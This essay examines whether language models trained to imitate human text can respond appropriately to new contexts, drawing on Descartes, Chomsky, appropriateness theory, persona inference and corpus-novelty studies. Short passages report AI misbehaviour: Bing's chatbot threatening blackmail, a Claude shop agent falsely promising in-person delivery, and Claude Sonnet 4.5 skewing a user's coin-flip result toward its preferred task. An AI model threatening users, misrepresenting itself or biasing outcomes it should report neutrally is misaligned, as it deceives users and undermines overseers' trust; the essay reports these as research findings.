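# Can imitation of human text yield appropriate rather than merely identical responses?

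## The question and the terms it needs

Imitation learning means training a system to behave as a demonstrator did, using records of the demonstrator's behaviour. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, start out this way, learning to predict human-written text piece by piece. A system trained like this might learn only to repeat the responses in its records, or it might also learn how people's responses depend on their circumstances. It could then respond appropriately in situations where nobody has responded before. How far imitation goes beyond repetition is partly a technical question about training, but it is also an old question in philosophy, and much of the difficulty is in deciding what "appropriately" means.

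A woman on holiday messages her neighbour, "The tortoise has got out again. The doorbell camera shows him heading for the road. Are you in?" People often answer "Are you in?" with "Yes, come round whenever you like," but that reply is useless here. An appropriate reply is "Going out now. He can live in our bath with a lettuce until Sunday," which quite possibly nobody had ever written before. To write it, the neighbour has to consider the road, the camera and the holiday, and recognise that the question is a request for help.

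### Three standards for a response

People discussing imitation tend to conflate three standards for a response: being identical to one that somebody has given, being indistinguishable from what a person would give, and being appropriate to the context.

The reply "Yes, come round whenever you like" is identical to an observed response and still fails the tortoise's owner. Copying does not even guarantee that a response will pass for a person's. If a help desk answers a customer's third and angriest message with the same sentence of sympathy it used for the first two, the customer will conclude that no person is reading, even if a human agent originally wrote the sentence. Repetition is sometimes appropriate, though. A witness taking an oath, for example, should repeat the set words rather than make up new ones.

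Human responses are often inappropriate. A visitor asks the way to the station and a passer-by confidently sends her in the wrong direction: nothing in the reply marks it as anything but human, and it makes her miss her train. The mismatch runs the other way too. Someone who asks for the product of two nine-digit numbers and gets it, correct, in a tenth of a second has received just what she wanted, and knows that no person supplied it. (The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, measures whether a machine can pass for human, so it would count this reply against the machine.)

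Let $x$ be the context, meaning everything a response can depend on: the preceding text, who is speaking to whom, the purpose and the setting. Let $y$ be a response, $D$ the training records, and $h(y \mid x)$ the probability that a person from the relevant population would respond with $y$ in context $x$.

- A response is a copy if $y$ occurs in $D$, word for word or in paraphrase. The context $x$ plays no part in this condition, which is why a copy can misfire so badly.
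- A system is indistinguishable from people if its own probabilities $\pi(y \mid x)$ equal $h(y \mid x)$. Strictly this is a property of a whole spread of responses, and one reply on its own cannot have it.
- A response is appropriate if $y$ belongs to $A(x)$, the set of responses that the people concerned would accept in that context. The set usually has many members, including some that no one has yet produced.

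A perfect imitator, which gives each response at exactly the human rate, therefore responds inappropriately as often as people do, with probability $1 - \sum_{y \in A(x)} h(y \mid x)$. If one passer-by in twenty misdirects the visitor, the perfect imitator will misdirect one visitor in twenty. So even perfect imitation would not make every response appropriate, though it would come close where people mostly respond well.

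### Descartes and Chomsky

In the *Discourse on Method* (1637), René Descartes proposed language as a way to tell people from machines. The linguist Noam Chomsky quotes the passage in *Cartesian Linguistics* (2009, first published in 1966). Descartes could easily conceive of a machine that utters words, even words that correspond to what someone does to it. It might ask what you want when touched in one place and cry out that you are hurting it when touched in another. But he could not conceive of a machine that rearranged its words to suit the occasion and always had an "appropriately meaningful answer to whatever is said in its presence", which he thought even very stupid people could manage.

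The key word is "whatever". A builder can fit an utterance to each touch because the list of touches is short, but there is no short list of the things people might say. Descartes's machine is in effect a table of contexts and replies, and the tortoise message is not in it. His example doesn't cover a machine that works out new entries from old ones, as a learner trained on examples might.

Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, points out that the passage contains more than one requirement: the machine must use words intelligibly, use them to declare thoughts of its own accord, and give replies that suit what others have said. Géraud de Cordemoy, a follower of Descartes, went further in 1668. He held that another being's signs should give the listener new ideas that still connect with what she already had in mind. This comes close to asking for responses that are both new and appropriate.

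Chomsky drew three features of ordinary language use from these writings. First, it is unbounded, since speakers combine a finite stock of parts into an endless range of messages. Second, it is free of control by stimuli, since the surroundings prompt what people say without determining it. A person in front of a red chair may say "red" or "chair", or remark on the weather. (The psychologist B. F. Skinner explained speech by the stimuli that control it, and Chomsky objected in 1959 that an observer can only name the stimulus after hearing the response.) Third, it is appropriate to circumstances, which means that other people in the conversation recognise a remark as fitting and might have said something similar themselves. The three have to occur together. A program that prints random words is unbounded and free of control by stimuli, but its output is not appropriate to any occasion. A fire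 alarm with a recorded voice says something appropriate, but it can only repeat that one message.

Appropriateness is the feature Chomsky defined least. He wrote that a "much more obscure relation of appropriateness" connects speech with its surroundings. He held that science could study the mental system that makes such speech possible, but that how people use that system might remain a mystery.

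Carchidi argues that language models lack all three features, or have them only in a weak sense. A model's input controls it, because it continues whatever text it receives and does not decide to keep silent. It can combine words without limit, but producing strings is not yet expressing thoughts. A chatbot's replies are appropriate for its users, but Carchidi counts this as merely "functional" because the fit is caused by the input and by developers training the model towards that goal. But if a caused response can never be appropriate, then no reply, however apt, could be evidence that a machine responds appropriately. That notion may be right for a theory of human freedom, which is what Carchidi wants to protect, but it is wrong for the tortoise's owner, who can judge whether a reply meets her situation without a view on what caused it. The question about imitation needs a definition of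 appropriateness that does not depend on the response's cause.

### What makes a response appropriate

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, offer one. Appropriateness, on their definition, is what guides individual action by prescribing and proscribing conduct, dress, speech or behaviour. A community's attitudes determine its content: if people stopped treating a behaviour as inappropriate, it would cease to be so. (They also propose that people decide what is appropriate by completing patterns, much as a language model does, but one can accept the definition without that theory.)

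Whether a response is appropriate depends on the immediate situation, the roles of the people involved and their culture. A voice that suits the street is too loud for a cinema, and a hard subject may have to wait if the other person is in pain. A man may joke about his own father's faults, but a friend who agrees too warmly that the father is "the worst" has overstepped. Leibo and colleagues borrow a story from the philosopher Peter Railton that shows the role of culture. A cancelled flight strands a traveller named Martha in Dallas, where she phones an old college friend and stays the night. In the morning she helps herself to food from the friend's fridge, and it does not occur to her to open the friend's diaries. If she had been stranded in Tokyo, where another college friend lives, she would not have known whether an unexpected call was polite, or whether an offer of dinner would offend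 her host. Martha may never have faced this exact situation in Dallas either, but she managed there because she knew how people like her treat friends, fridges and diaries, and that knowledge would not have been enough in Tokyo.

The same words can therefore be appropriate in one context and inappropriate in another, even when the speaker hasn't changed. Leibo and colleagues imagine one language model behind two icons on a phone, one labelled as technical support and the other as a comedy-writing assistant. The model has the same abilities under either icon, but a joke that suits the comedy assistant may be inappropriate from technical support, because the user sets the context by choosing an icon.

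Appropriateness is also partly arbitrary. Mourners in one place wear black but could have settled on another colour. Russian Christians once suffered persecution over whether to cross themselves with two fingers or three. Arbitrary standards can still matter and serve a purpose. In a later paper, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) note that dietary and hygiene rules with arbitrary religious origins may have protected communities from disease long before anyone knew why. But insofar as a standard is arbitrary, newcomers can't deduce it and have to learn it from the people who hold it. This gives some reason to expect imitation to be useful here, perhaps more than in arithmetic, where one can work out the answer alone.

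Approval and disapproval hold a standard in place. Leibo and colleagues call this sanctioning, and it ranges from smiles, frowns and gossip to formal punishment. Children of two or three can infer a rule after seeing it followed once, and will object when somebody breaks it. Written records preserve much of this sanctioning. A forum thread may contain a rude answer, a complaint about it and a moderator's warning, so text carries evidence about which responses people accept as well as which ones they give. Standards also change. In an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, the whole group adopted a rival convention once the minority that kept to it passed roughly a quarter of the group. A collection of text ends on some date, and $A(x)$ may change after that.

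An appropriate response is one that fits its context by the standards of the people concerned, whether or not anyone has given it before. It need not be morally good. Slaveholding societies had firm standards of proper conduct, and a system that learned to respond appropriately by those standards would have learned something abhorrent.

### How developers train language models

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, which turns imitation into ordinary prediction: given the situation, predict what the demonstrator did. *LM-GRASP* (2026), a paper on scheduling problems in which the demonstrator is a search program, gives the standard measure of error. In the notation used above it is

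$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big],$$

the average, over the records, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the demonstrator's actual response. Training adjusts the system to make this number small.

Next-token prediction is behavioural cloning applied to text, as *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) both set out. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses the example of "The quick brown fox", after which the model should give a high probability to "jumps", and then to "over". Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole passage. The penalty for each token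 is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so it is about 0.69 if the model gave "jumps" a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. Because the penalty depends only on the probability of the token the writer used, the model gets no credit here for "leaps", which would have fitted just as well.

A base model is a language model that has had only this training, on a large body of text. It continues documents, so given a question, it may supply an answer or a second question, as an exam paper might. Supervised fine-tuning trains a base model further on a smaller set of chosen example responses. It uses the same next-token objective, so it is also imitation, but of a more select group of demonstrators. In reinforcement learning, the system produces its own outputs, a person or program scores them, and training raises the expected score, with no example to match. STaR, one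 of three methods that *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) compares, combines elements of both approaches. The model generates responses, the procedure discards those that score zero, and ordinary next-token training follows on the rest. This repeats for several rounds, so the model learns to imitate its own successful responses.

Developers train current assistants by all of these methods, so an assistant's behaviour does not by itself show what imitation can do. For example, safety researchers in 2016 worried about how to specify that a cleaning robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but set stray phones aside. Leibo and colleagues reply that language models already account for the fact that a phone is more likely to belong to someone, and they credit this common sense to training on human language at scale. They may well be right,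 but an assistant that handles the phone correctly could do so because of its original text, examples somebody chose or scores on its own attempts. Failures are just as hard to trace to one kind of training. Leibo and colleagues also complain that too many systems talk like a corporate customer-service representative whatever the setting, and that manner could easily come from the later training. To isolate imitation, one has to study base models, compare a base model with the assistant built from it, or train a small model on records whose contents the experimenter knows in full.

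## How a learner trained on examples answers a context it has not seen

Behavioural cloning lowers the loss $L$, the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the demonstrations, so what a system learns depends on which probabilities minimise $L$. Suppose that in some context 70% of people answer "yes" and 30% answer "no". A system that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of about 0.76 in that context, because its loss on each "no" is high. A system that gives the two answers equal probability has a loss of about 0.69. The minimum is about 0.61, when "yes" has a probability of exactly 0.7. A system that always answers "yes" has an infinite loss, even though "yes" is the most common answer, because it gives "no" a probability of zero.

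The general case works the same way. With unlimited data, the average loss in a context $x$ splits into two terms:

$$-\sum_y h(y \mid x)\log \pi(y \mid x) \;=\; -\sum_y h(y \mid x)\log h(y \mid x) \;+\; \sum_y h(y \mid x)\log\frac{h(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}.$$

Training cannot change the term before the plus sign, which is the entropy of people's responses, a measure of how unpredictable people are in that context. The term after the plus sign is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the system's probabilities from people's, which is zero when $\pi$ equals $h$ and positive otherwise. So a system that can represent any pattern of probabilities minimizes its loss by giving each response as often as people do. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) state this result for language models in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, provided that training converges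 and the text is representative of what people write.

The target $h(y \mid x)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each response in a given context. A system that had learned the rule could answer the tortoise message even if nobody had sent it before, because neighbours respond to such messages in some regular way. Unlimited data would include every context that can arise, but real records are finite. A context missing from the records adds no term to the loss, so the objective does not constrain the response to it.

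### Tables and rules

A lookup table fits the records perfectly and does nothing else. It lists every context in $D$ with the responses people gave there and how often they gave them. No system can have a lower loss on those records, but the table, like Descartes's machine, has no reply to the tortoise message. A low loss on the training records is therefore no evidence that a system has learned a rule. (The philosopher Ned Block imagined a table that covered every sensible conversation of a given length, but nobody could compile it.)

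A real table would lack most contexts. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, count every possible sequence of tokens as a context, so the number of contexts grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ texts of twenty tokens, whereas training on ten trillion tokens supplies about $10^{13}$ contexts. Nearly all of the $10^{94}$ texts are gibberish, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber the recorded ones.

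People produce new contexts even when someone restricts the subject. For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), researchers at DeepMind put pairs of people into a simulated playroom. One of them made up an instruction, starting from one of 24 basic prompts such as asking the other player to bring an object, and the other carried it out. The 610,608 episodes contained 320,144 different utterances by the people giving instructions, and each episode took place in a newly generated room. A table of rooms and instructions would hardly ever find a match. DeepMind's artificial agents learned largely by imitating these records, and the researchers report that their abilities went beyond the literal experiences in the data. (The training also had agents interact with each other and used some extra objectives, which improved on cloning alone, so cloning can't take all the credit.)

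A neural network computes every response from the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than looking up stored entries. If an adjustment makes a good reply to "My dog has got out, are you in?" more probable, it also changes the replies to messages about cats and tortoises. This sharing makes some transfer from old contexts to new ones unavoidable, whether or not it helps. Limited capacity favours useful transfer, because a network that can't store every training example separately will reach a lower loss if it uses its parameters for patterns that hold across many examples.

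Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing a worked solution to "What is 347 × 28?" requires a method for multiplying such numbers. A table of every product of a three-digit number and a two-digit number would need 81,000 entries. Long multiplication takes far less space to describe, and it also works for pairs that don't appear in the training text.

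None of this guarantees that a network will learn the right rule. Infinitely many rules agree on the records and differ elsewhere, and the loss on the records cannot choose between them. Which rule a network ends up with depends on its design and on the training procedure, and large networks also have room to memorise a good deal of text. Marks and colleagues mention models that state that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and models that respond bizarrely to altered versions of well-known riddles. With the riddles, one plausible explanation is that the familiar answer stays highly probable after somebody has changed the wording that made it correct. That would be copying in a context that only resembles the original. (Researchers can measure how far generated text departs from training text, but distance alone doesn't show whether the text fits.)

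Sun and van der Schaar describe a learner that has only records, and cannot try things out, as strictly confined to the behaviour those records cover. For language, that behaviour must extend beyond the recorded texts themselves, or no model could sensibly answer a new message. Still, if a network generalises badly to a context outside its records, nothing in the records will correct it.

### Inferring who is speaking

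Text comes from many kinds of speaker, and the same words call for different replies depending on who is replying. Let $r$ be the role of the person responding, including their beliefs and aims as well as their job. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(y \mid r, x)\, p(r \mid x).$$

The probability of a response is a weighted average, across roles, of the probability that someone in each role would give it, where the weights are how probable each role is in this context. Kang and colleagues use the same formula with an integral instead of a sum, which is why they call base models "persona mixture models".

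Suppose a caller says that her father has died. The text so far does not show whether she has phoned a friend or her bank, and the two are equally likely. A friend would ask for the death certificate with probability 0.02 and a bank clerk with probability 0.6, so the overall probability of the request is

$$0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.31.$$

This is far too high for a friend and only about half of what it should be for a clerk. Now suppose the transcript begins with a bank's greeting. A friend might answer the phone like that with probability 0.001, as a joke, and a clerk with probability 0.2. By Bayes' rule the probability that the speaker is a clerk rises to

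$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.001} \approx 0.995,$$

and the probability of the request rises to $0.995 \times 0.6 + 0.005 \times 0.02$, or about 0.60.

A network can learn this without anyone labelling the speaker as a clerk. The greeting helps predict later words, so a network that uses it has a lower loss. Roles also help with new contexts. A network trained on thousands of clerks' replies about lost cards and mortgages has evidence about how clerks talk, and can combine it with evidence about bereavement from letters and novels.

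The formula, however, is an identity that holds for any population of speakers, so it proves nothing about networks. A system could in principle match $h$ without representing speakers internally. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) used an artificial encyclopedia to test whether a network does represent them. One third of the encyclopedia's authors believed a set of propositions A, one third believed a different set B, and one third believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each document listed ten propositions by a single author, who was not identified. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the text of 10,000 such documents.

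The trained network's documents contradicted one another, as the encyclopedia's did, but most were consistent within themselves: 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and 36% fitted only an author who believed everything. A simple classifier identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal activity partway through a document. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for A documents, it wrote as an A author 89% of the time. So the network had inferred the author without being given labels, and the inference controlled what it wrote next.

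Real authors are much less tidy, but real text provides similar evidence. Andreas describes an experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. One unit in the network distinguished positive from negative reviews with 92% accuracy, and fixing it at an extreme value changed the attitude of the reviews the network generated. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control character traits in more recent models.

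Andreas also shows how the inference can work in a full-sized language model, and how it can fail. He gave GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf together in a vacuum chamber. The usual version of the story has a feather instead of a leaf, so the prompt differed at least slightly from it. When Pat was a physicist, the model had her correctly predict that they would fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had her predict that the ball would land first, and then explained her mistake. But given the opening "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died", the same model wrote that the mother always used to make it for the narrator as a child. No author with a consistent set of beliefs would write both the opening and that continuation. The version of GPT-3 he used had been trained further after imitation, so neither result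 cleanly tests imitation alone.

### Bland replies and wrong roles

The bank example, with two more responses added, can also explain why an imitator sometimes gives bland replies. Suppose a friend and a clerk would each say "I'm so sorry" with probability 0.35, and only a friend would say "I'm coming round now", with probability 0.5. Before the greeting, the overall probabilities are 0.35 for "I'm so sorry", 0.31 for the request for the certificate and 0.25 for "I'm coming round now". A system that always picks the most probable response will say "I'm so sorry" because both speakers might say it, although it is neither speaker's most probable response. After the greeting, the request for the certificate becomes the most probable, at about 0.60.

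A system can avoid this blandness by choosing responses at random in proportion to their probabilities, as a perfect imitator would. But about three times in ten it will then ask for a death certificate when the caller may well have phoned a friend. Random choice restores the variety of human replies, but the system still lacks the missing information about the role. A person would often ask who was calling or wait for the next sentence, but an imitator will do so only if people did so in similar transcripts.

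Current assistants may sound bland for other reasons, since their later training selects a single role. *LLMs roleplay characters*, a forum post, attributes this to developers who specified that the assistant should be cheerful, helpful and harmless to the company's reputation, and left the model to infer what sort of person behaves like that. The model inferred somebody with a "customer service voice". The post offers no experiment, but its explanation would account for the blandness Leibo and colleagues complain about.

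An imitator that puts too much weight on the wrong role can accurately imitate a speaker who is wrong for the context. Stephanie Lin and colleagues wrote TruthfulQA, a set of questions for which the most frequent answer on the internet is false. Andreas reports that models given an ordinary question-and-answer prompt were truthful about 38% of the time, and that larger models did worse than smaller ones. This makes sense if the larger models were better at imitating the people who usually answer such questions. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the figure to 58%, although it contained no information about the questions. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to less than 20%. So the models could already have given some of the true answers, but the ordinary prompt lacked evidence that a truthful person was speaking. Role inference alone does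 not explain why 42% of answers were still wrong with the professor prompt.

A model can also misidentify the kind of document it is continuing. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, an assistant made by Anthropic, "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that normally marks a conversation. It continued with technical data for a programming notebook, as if the request were text in a file. That is a reasonable way to continue some documents, but it doesn't help a user who wants a poem. They also describe a Claude model that was running a vending-machine business and told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. A human shopkeeper could properly say that, but it is false coming from software, even if it accurately reproduces how shopkeepers talk.

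### Simulators and role-players

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds build a general account of chatbots on this idea. A developer turns a base model into a chatbot by placing a description of a helpful assistant, and perhaps some sample dialogue, before the user's words. The model then continues the text as somebody fitting the description would. Shanahan and colleagues call this role-play. They also give a more exact version, drawing on an essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, in which the model is a simulator that can generate many characters, or simulacra. The conversation so far is consistent with a range of characters, and new text narrows the range. In the formula, this range is the distribution $p(r \mid x)$.

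Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot asked to do the same generates answers consistent with its earlier ones, without settling on an object. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names something that fits. If the user has it generate that reply again, it may name a different object that fits equally well. One transcript could look exactly like a fair human game, and only the second attempt reveals the difference. Training on transcripts should be expected to produce this behavior, because the record of a human game contains the answers but not the thinking behind them. Shanahan and colleagues note that recording the object in a hidden note would remove the difference.

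The account also explains how a chatbot can drift into a role that nobody intended. The opening description is short, and as the conversation grows, the user's words make up more of the evidence about which character the chatbot is playing. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened one user with blackmail and claimed to be in love with another. Shanahan and colleagues point out that novels and screenplays contain many rejected lovers and hostile machines, so a conversation that begins to resemble such a story makes those characters more probable. The chatbot may then give responses that fit the character but are inappropriate for a search engine.

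*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI systems, compares a language model to an accomplished actor who can play a gangster or an autocrat, even when asked to improvise something wholly new. It argues that convincing gangster talk is poor evidence of the actor's own intentions. Shanahan and colleagues go further and hold that a base model has no authentic voice behind its roles and no beliefs of its own.

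Some philosophers object to that last step. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, each a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. The blogger pauldfr, who has defended a related view with Harvey Lederman, denies that research on personas shows an absence of mental states, because each conversation with a model might be an agent with its own beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and leaves out phenomenology, meaning what, if anything, the conversation is like from the inside. The formula requires replies to depend on an inferred role, and it would hold whether or not that role comes with beliefs.

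### How well models play their roles

Several papers from 2026 test how far a model's text follows the role it is given. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) used 145,090 posts and comments by language-model agents with assigned personas. A classifier correctly identified which of 43 personas had produced a text 32.6% of the time, against 2.3% by chance, so the agents did not all write in one voice. But the classifier counted words and short strings of characters, so an agent with a fisherman's persona could be easy to identify just because it mentions fish in every post, even if it doesn't talk much like a fisherman.

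Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, studied characters' actions as well as their speech. They froze 40 books and scripts partway through, had six models play the characters from there, and kept the author's own continuation for comparison. At each of 3,846 decision points, they also checked what the model did without the persona. Interviews within the stories showed that the personas remained present, and the characters followed them. Yet the stories drifted from the originals in the same direction, becoming flatter and cooler and leaving their tensions unresolved. A character can apparently stay recognisable while making choices the author would not have given it.

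Some of that flattening may come from training after imitation. Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their developers' instruction-tuned versions at writing the human side of a conversation. In one dataset, people planned a trip with an assistant while holding a private list of preferences, such as outdoor seating. When the assistant opened by asking how the user was, the person and the base model both replied that they were fine. The instruction-tuned model gave the same reply but immediately asked for recommendations with outdoor seating. On average, the instruction-tuned models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per utterance, compared with about 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

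Kang and colleagues also compared the whole range of replies using MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 that is close to 1 when two collections of text are statistically hard to tell apart. Base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 against human replies on three datasets, and their instruction-tuned versions scored substantially lower. This is good evidence that imitation training approximates the human distribution. It is weaker evidence about appropriateness, because MAUVE compares whole collections of replies. Shuffling a model's replies among the conversations would leave the score unchanged, though most of the replies would no longer make sense. A separate comparison of the order in which speakers requested and supplied information partly addresses this problem. Base models were usually closer to people than the instruction-tuned versions on this measure, but for some models the gap was small,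 and for the Qwen2.5 models the base versions were not closer.

Even a model that has identified the right role may not be able to play it. Kang and colleagues found it hard to make models "unknow" enough for a simulated novice to make as many mistakes as a real one. Base models produce typical human errors and wrong methods, but usually less often than people do. In the formula, the problem is in $p(y \mid r, x)$, the distribution of responses that the model attributes to the role, so more evidence about who is speaking will not fix it.

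Shanahan and colleagues restrict their account to base models and warn that the distinction between simulator and character might break down after further training. Marks and colleagues revise the account for assistants, arguing that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training mostly refines one of them, the assistant. They cite evidence that assistants reuse internal representations from the base model, but they also report an experimental result that a pure simulator should not have produced.

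Marks and colleagues wrote a message in the voice of a human user who proposes to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the model will work out a probability with dice, and if tails, it will write a program for poisoning a city's water. The message stops just before the user reports the result, leaving the model to supply the next word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the message, it tended to favour whichever result led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. The coin belongs to the user, so the assistant's preferences should not affect the result. Marks and colleagues suggest that the assistant's traits may have carried over to other characters, or that the model may have acquired preferences of its own outside any character, but they do not claim to know which.

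## How far generated text departs from the training text

A model that convincingly plays a bank clerk may have learned how clerks respond, or it may be repeating lines a clerk once wrote. Researchers can look for repetition by comparing a model's output with its training text, but the result depends on what they count as a match.

### Shared words and shared meaning

The simpler method looks for shared sequences of words. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and a text's n-gram novelty is the share of its n-grams that appear nowhere in the training data. This measure reliably finds word-for-word copying, but it can miss a paraphrase. Suppose the training data contain the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", and a model writes "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". The original headline contains only one of the output's seven two-word sequences, "polar bear",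 and none of its six three-word sequences. At $n = 3$ the output is therefore entirely new, unless those sequences occur elsewhere in the data. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) takes this pair from a standard test of similarity, where people rated the two headlines at 0.96 on a scale where 1 means completely equivalent.

The other method compares meanings. An embedding model turns a passage $y$ into a list of numbers $\phi(y)$, which one can picture as an arrow, and passages with similar meanings should get arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define the semantic novelty of an output as its distance from the nearest passage $d$ in the training data $D$:

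$$\min_{d \in D}\big(1 - \cos(\phi(y), \phi(d))\big).$$

The nine embedding models in Cao's example gave the two headlines cosines between 0.82 and 0.95, so this measure would probably catch the paraphrase. But eight of the nine put the first headline even closer to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie. The example is harder than most, since the paraphrase was closer than the negation about 77% of the time across all the pairs that people rated as nearly equivalent. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) also notes high cosines for pairs like "I go to school" and "I do not go to school". So if the training data contain a neighbour's offer to take in a tortoise, a refusal in similar words could look like a near copy of it.

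### Searching a whole training corpus

Davydov and colleagues studied SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small language models from the company Hugging Face, which has published their training data. The largest SmolLM2 model has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 11 trillion tokens (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025, *SmolLM2*). Closely comparing every output with every training passage would take too much computation at that scale, so Davydov and colleagues narrowed the search in stages.

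The researchers first cut the training corpus into chunks of 512 tokens, each overlapping the next by 50, and computed an embedding for every chunk. For each generated text, they retrieved the 100 chunks with the closest embeddings. They then cut the generated text and these candidates into shorter pieces and used ColBERTv2, a more precise model, to find the best match for each piece. ColBERTv2 compares passages token by token, whereas an embedding represents a whole passage as a single vector. They repeated the comparison with pieces of 50, 100 and so on up to 500 tokens, because a model can reuse a familiar sentence in an otherwise new page. A hundred candidates seem to be enough, since the best match usually came from the first 20.

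The resulting scores are hard to interpret on their own. Human writing that is absent from the corpus still has fairly close matches there, because people often say similar things, and retrieval tools also tend to favour short passages. Davydov and colleagues therefore divided each raw score $s$ by the median score of held-out human text cut into pieces of the same length $k$:

$$\text{calibrated similarity} = \frac{s}{\tilde{\mu}_H^{(k)}}.$$

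If human pieces of 100 tokens had a median score of 20 and a model's piece scored 25, the model's piece would have a calibrated similarity of 1.25. A value of 1 means the output is as close to the corpus as new human writing typically is, and a higher value means it is closer and so less novel.

### Writing with and without a context

For open-ended writing, the human text was 1,210 documents from Reddit and scientific papers, each 2,500 to 7,500 tokens long. Davydov and colleagues tested eight models, with a base and an instruction-tuned version at each of two sizes in two model families. In one condition, the models continued from 1,000 tokens of each document. In the other, they had no context, so the base models started from an empty prompt and the instruction-tuned models received a neutral request such as "Generate a text".

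With a context, the SmolLM models scored about 1, so their continuations were about as close to the corpus as new human writing. But in Davydov and colleagues' tests, the models still differed significantly from the human text in 31 of 40 comparisons, one for each model and length. SmolLM2's continuations were slightly closer to the corpus than human text. Without a context, both families wrote text closer to the corpus, and the difference was significant in 79 of 80 comparisons. This makes sense because a model with nothing to respond to will mostly produce what is common in its training text, while a context can lead it to a subject the corpus hardly covers.

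The base models' results suggest that imitation alone can produce text hardly closer to the training data than a person's would be. However, a continuation can also be far from the training data because it makes no sense. Davydov and colleagues checked by hand 50 texts that each SmolLM2 model wrote without a context. They removed the incoherent ones, up to 16% of a model's texts, and the trends stayed the same. Davydov and colleagues report no such check for the continuations.

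Even without a context, the models did not simply recite documents. Calibrated similarity generally fell as the pieces got longer, whereas a model reciting a document would stay close to it for pages. Still, Davydov and colleagues conclude that models draw on their training data over much longer stretches than earlier counts of shared n-grams had indicated, because those counts miss long passages that a model has reworded. That conclusion is a little too strong. A person who has never seen the corpus will also write passages that resemble something in it, so a close match doesn't prove that the model used the matching passage. Proving that would require estimating how the output would change if the passage had been missing from training.

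### Correct answers to three tasks

A random string of words resembles nothing in the corpus, so it would score as highly novel. To avoid counting errors as novelty, Davydov and colleagues compared tasks using only correct answers. The tasks were school maths problems, TruthfulQA questions, which invite common misconceptions, and requests to rewrite a text. For the rewrites, which have no single correct answer, they required a minimum overlap in wording with a reference version.

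Correct maths solutions were closest to the corpus, while rewrites and TruthfulQA answers were more novel. Davydov and colleagues attribute this to the small number of ways to set out a correct calculation. But they calibrated the maths and TruthfulQA scores against each test's reference answers. A language model had written the references for the rewriting task, so they calibrated those scores against the Reddit posts and papers instead. Because the denominators differ, the scores are easier to compare within a task than between tasks.

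On every task, the instruction-tuned SmolLM2 models gave more novel correct answers than their base versions, at both sizes and every length. In the older SmolLM family, this happened consistently only on TruthfulQA. Davydov and colleagues infer that instruction tuning teaches a model to answer in more diverse ways instead of reproducing a standard answer from its training text.

The instruction-tuned models' answers may score as novel because the scores compare them only with the text from the first stage of training. Ben Allal and colleagues then trained SmolLM2 on SmolTalk, a collection of example conversations, rewrites and summaries, much of it written by larger language models. Davydov and colleagues don't list SmolTalk among the datasets they searched, so a sentence copied from it would count as new. When asked "How many people are in your family?", the larger instruction-tuned SmolLM2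 model apologised that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. This reply scored 0.52, which makes it very novel, although Davydov and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning explicitly taught this behaviour. The base model's answer, "I have no comment", scored 4.18, which is less novel. The usual prompt for TruthfulQA contains that sentence as a sample answer, so the model may well have copied it from the prompt. Instruction tuning moved the answers away from the original corpus, but it isn't clear how many were new to the model.

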